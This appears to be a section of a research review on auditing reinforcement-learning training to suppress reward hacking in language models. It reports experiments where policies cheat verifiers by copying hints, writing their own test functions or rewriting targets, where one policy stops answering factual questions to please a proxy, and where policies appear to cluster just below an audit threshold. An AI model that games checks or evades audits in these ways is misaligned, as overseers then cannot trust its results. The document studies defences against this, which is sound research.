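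### Reweighting sparse audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use audits to estimate which changes to the policy make exploits more common, and then push against those changes. They assume a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Correct answers and exploits both earn 1, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either. Training can still favour the more common of the two. In a simple policy with one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct answers changes at the rate

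(1 − acceptance rate) × (share of exploits − share of correct answers).

If exploits start out more common, they pull further ahead.

Their correction works as follows:

1. It audits each accepted answer with probability ρ.
2. It gives each exploit it finds a weight of 1/ρ, the same inverse-probability correction as before, and estimates the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to produce more exploits.
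3. It removes the part of this direction that would also change the overall acceptance rate.
4. It moves the parameters the opposite way, on top of the usual GRPO step.

The acceptance rate is the share of correct answers plus the share of exploits. If the correction doesn't change this rate, the share of correct answers rises by as much as the share of exploits falls.

Moya and colleagues prove that exploits decline whenever the correction is stronger than the pressure towards them from the ordinary reward. Let q be the share of exploits among accepted answers, D an upper limit on that pressure, and s the strength of the correction. Then at time t

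q(t) ≤ q(0) · e^(−st) + D/(4s) · (1 − e^(−st)).

If D is 0.4, exploits could still settle at 10% of accepted answers when s is 1, and at 1% when s is 10. The theorem requires exact gradients, a correction that keeps its strength throughout, and audits that cover every exploit the policy gives. Partial coverage can be enough if the estimated direction still points towards exploits in general.

The experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with twelve others according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a "hint" with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could pass the check with a wrong answer by copying the hint. Training lasted 20 rounds with 16 answers each, and the table averages five runs.

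| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with the correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run instead of 293. The differences in results between audit rates were within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points. A version without step 3 ended at 96–98% correct, so that step was not essential, though it raised correctness sooner with full auditing.

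The task favours audits because it has one obvious exploit, the starting policy already used that exploit in 39% of its answers, and the audit labels are correct by construction. Moya and colleagues warn that small audit probabilities produce large weights, so a single update may fail to discourage exploits. They did not test probabilities below 25%.

### Frequent mild audits against rare severe ones

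Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested lower audit rates in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Borrowing from the economics of regulation, they use "rent" to mean proxy reward that isn't matched by true quality. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the proxy was a reward model built on the same base model. The auditor was a pair of larger reward models, with about 8 billion parameters each, whose average score served as the gold reward.

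Each answer earned its proxy reward unless it was audited. An audited answer earned its gold reward, minus a fine if the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a tolerance. The fine was F times the excess beyond that tolerance, which was set so that only 10% of the starting policy's answers exceeded it. p × F was 1 in all three main conditions. A further condition used targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy from the Llama family did.

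Each run lasted 600 steps with 512 answers per step. The win rate in the table is how often two other language models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's on 300 prompts. The last column is the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward.

| Audits | Fine F | Win rate | Unmatched share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
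| 5% at random | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted (8.2% in practice) | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Every answer, gold reward only | – | 75.7% | below zero |

Across the three conditions with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the rise to noise. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 with audits at 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined answers dominated the updates when audits were rare.

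The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because each audit also replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward. A policy that is audited more often therefore trains on more gold reward, regardless of the fine. At a 5% audit rate, audits without a fine raised the win rate by 1.4 points, a third of the gain with the fine. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this check at 20%. If the gain without fines grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 5.6 points at 20%, more than the total gain of 4.8 points they measured.

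Two remedies that don't use audits did worse than no remedy at all. Penalizing length reduced the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two proxy scores reduced it to 61.4%.

### Which answers to audit

Li and colleagues ask how to allocate a fixed audit budget in GRPO. A weaker check accepts or rejects every answer, and a stronger check can examine some of the accepted ones. If only one answer in a group of 16 passes the weaker check, its advantage is 3.75. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. If all 16 pass, the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the policy. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly when few other answers to the same prompt pass, which tends to happen on hard problems.

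The effect of an audit also depends on the reward given to caught exploits. Suppose passing earns reward a and failing earns b, and an audit catches all four exploits in a group whose other twelve samples are failures. If caught exploits get b, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If they get 2b − a, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it, every advantage changes sign. Training then makes the exploits less likely, exactly as strongly as it would have made them more likely without the audit.

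With this penalty, the value of an audit in a group made up of exploits and failures is proportional to the advantage that it reverses. One audit in the group with a single exploit is worth nearly seven in the group with 12. The resulting rule is to audit whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes, until a fixed share of all passing answers has been checked. Li and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the total push towards exploits at the current policy, among rules that audit whole groups, select them only by the number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that the value of an audit does not rise with the number of passes, which can fail if groups with few passes contain mostly correct answers to hard problems.

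In the first test, Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to LeetCode programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own test function. Training lasted 40 steps and started from a policy that cheated in 24% of its answers. Each audit rule checked a third of the passing answers and used the penalty 2b − a.

| Audit rule | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
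| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | near zero |

The ranges cover three runs. The audit budget was a share of the passing answers, so the last rule used fewer audits as exploits disappeared. In total, it used about half as many as either random rule.

The earlier calculation helps explain why random audits failed. Relative to the reward for a failure, in units of a − b, an exploit gets 1 if it escapes and −1 if an audit catches it, so F is 1. With p at one third, the average is 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33, so exploits still get more reward than failures. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes makes exploits get less reward than failures, on average, where training would reinforce exploits most. Exploits still get more reward than failures where training would reinforce them only weakly.

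The same rule failed with a weaker penalty or a smaller budget. When caught exploits got b, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left 46% exploits, no better than the 42% with random groups. With the full penalty but a budget of 10%, exploits stayed at 40% and 45% in two runs, while a budget of 20% brought them below 0.3%. A much heavier penalty with the 10% budget kept exploits at 2% for a while, but they rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% within ten steps of further training.

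Li and colleagues could often predict the result from the starting policy by calculating whether the total push on exploits was positive or negative. The sign predicted the result correctly in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with preregistered predictions. The size of the push was less useful for prediction, since one rule made the push more negative than their own rule did but performed worse in training.

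### Equal expectation, different results

The second test gives stronger evidence that noise matters. Qwen2.5-3B had to reach a target number with arithmetic and could cheat by rewriting the target. Li and colleagues compared their rule with a method that audits groups at random and divides each correction by the audit probability. For a given policy, this method makes the same update on average as auditing every answer. At an audit rate of 28%, it reduced exploits to between 0.4% and 2.2% late in training, but in three runs its accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points below the rule's.

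Auditing every answer, by contrast, gave an accuracy within about two points of the rule's. The loss therefore came from the randomness of the estimate and from how the method distributed its audits, rather than from the average direction of the updates. In a single run, auditing groups with few passes more often, while still dividing by the audit probability, recovered 6.8 points.

A related method divided the correction by p for single answers instead of groups. With p = 0.28, a = 1.2 and b = 0.2, a caught exploit received 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.9, so exploits earned −0.8 on average. Late in training, exploits fell below 1% of answers, but accuracy was again 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with the rule. Some of these policies also gave very long answers, many of which hit the length limit, but the accuracy gap remained when only finished answers were compared.

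### Do targeted audits work better than random ones?

Wang and colleagues found targeted and random audits about equally efficient, while Li and colleagues found that whether training worked depended on targeting. Differences between the experiments could explain this. On LeetCode, exploits still increased expected reward under random audits with a fixed penalty. When Li and colleagues divided the corrections by the audit probability, random audits of whole groups reduced exploits to below 2% in two of three LeetCode runs and to 3.4% in the third. Targeting therefore helps most when the penalty is too small for random audits to deter exploits.

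The audits also had different targets. Disagreement between two proxies suggests that an answer may be overrated, but it doesn't measure how strongly training will reinforce that answer, which depends directly on the number of passes in a group. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial audits, but they also checked 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Per thousand audits, targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points and random ones by 0.28. At the same planned rate, targeted audits led random ones by 2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3.

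A policy may also learn to avoid a predictable audit. Wang and colleagues used a method that economists use to detect tax avoidance and looked for an excess of answers just below the disagreement threshold. They found 3.7% more such answers than expected with targeted audits and 0.1% more with random ones. The interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, includes zero, so the evidence is weak.

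Auditing the groups with the fewest passes uses no fixed threshold, but it leaves the groups with many passes unchecked. When Li and colleagues used the weaker penalty b, the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes grew from about half to over 80%, so the audits covered few of the exploits that mattered. A mixed design could reserve some random audits for these groups, but that would leave fewer audits for the groups where training pushes hardest.

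### Fewer exploits and better answers

A policy that admits failure on every problem has no exploits but could still have a large regret, so suppressing exploits does not guarantee finding the best policy. On new LeetCode problems, exploits made up at most 0.3% of answers after training with the rule of Li and colleagues, compared with about half after random group audits, yet the two kinds of policy solved about equally many problems. Suppressing more exploits brought no detectable gain in programming ability, at least within 40 steps.

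Rare, severe audits had a similar effect. Checking 2% of answers with a fine of 50 cut the unmatched share of the proxy gain from 41% to 20%, but raised the win rate by only 0.6 points. Targeted audits cut the unmatched share to 5%, but the final gold reward was the same as without audits. The judges still preferred those answers, so the policy improved on one measure of quality but not the other.

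Removing one fault can also introduce another. Wang and colleagues asked their models about invented laws, studies and companies. Before reinforcement learning, one Llama policy made up details in 95% of its answers. After training against a Llama-based proxy without audits, it did so in only 30%. But the share of ordinary factual questions it left unanswered rose from 21% to 98%, because this proxy rewarded advice on how to look things up. An audit that counted only invented details would have shown a large improvement.

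Audits are also limited by what the auditor can recognise. The strong check on LeetCode was the problem's full test suite, which Li and colleagues treat as reliable, while Wolf and colleagues and Wang and colleagues took their gold rewards from larger models. If such an auditor misses half of the exploits of some kind, an audit rate of 20% catches only 10% of them, and the fine needed to make them unprofitable rises from 4 to 9. If it misses all of them, no audit rate or fine can deter them. Penalising other exploits then makes this kind relatively more attractive, and the audit results improve as the policy adopts it.
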